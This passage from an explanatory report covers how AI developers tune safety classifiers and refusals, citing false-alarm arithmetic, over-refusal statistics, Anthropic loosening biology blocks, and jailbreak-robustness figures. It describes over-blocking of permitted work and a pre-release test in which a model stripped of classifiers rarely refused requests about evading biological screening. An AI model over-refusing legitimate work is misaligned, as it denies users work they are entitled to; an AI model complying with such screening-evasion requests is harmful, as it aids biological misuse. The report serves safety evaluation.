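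A service can also apply stricter rules where harmful requests are more common. Suppose one request in 100 from a suspicious group of accounts is harmful. In every 10,000 requests, the original classifier would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 50 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its flags would be right. OpenAI uses more conservative settings for accounts it considers higher-risk. This approach doesn't help against an attacker who sends a single message from a new account.

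Anthropic has had to adjust the balance repeatedly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut by about 85% the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocked. The system still blocked work that could serve both research and weapons, such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that most of the requests blocked earlier were for work Anthropic was willing to allow.

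Anthropic has accepted more false alarms in its defences against cyberattacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking than its predecessors, and acknowledges that the classifiers will block some harmless uses. These classifiers produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more often than Claude Opus 5's.

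Such blocks are separate from over-refusal by the model itself. Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. A Fable 5.1 user may therefore get a refusal that the model alone would not have given. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, while giving harmless responses to most single-turn harmful requests.

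### Protection in the models of late 2026

The leading developers now combine trained refusals with classifiers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos. Offering both reduces false alarms for approved researchers and keeps the safeguards in place for the public.

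OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributes the model's greater robustness to new training techniques and says that it extends to longer interactions. These figures are averages over jailbreaks on one subject, so the model could still be vulnerable to a particular style of jailbreak.

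Results for a whole system can also hide a weak layer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example from outside testing of OpenAI's newest model. With all safeguards on, every version refused the requests in a test about evading biological screening. When the testers used an early version without the system's classifiers, the model rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The testers would have missed the problem if they had tried only the complete product, and an attack that got past the classifiers would have met little resistance from the model.

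Developers can also retrain a classifier quickly once they know about an attack. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls on the models in over 99% of cases. Blocking a known technique is much easier than blocking one the developer has never seen, so this result is weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle an unfamiliar poem.
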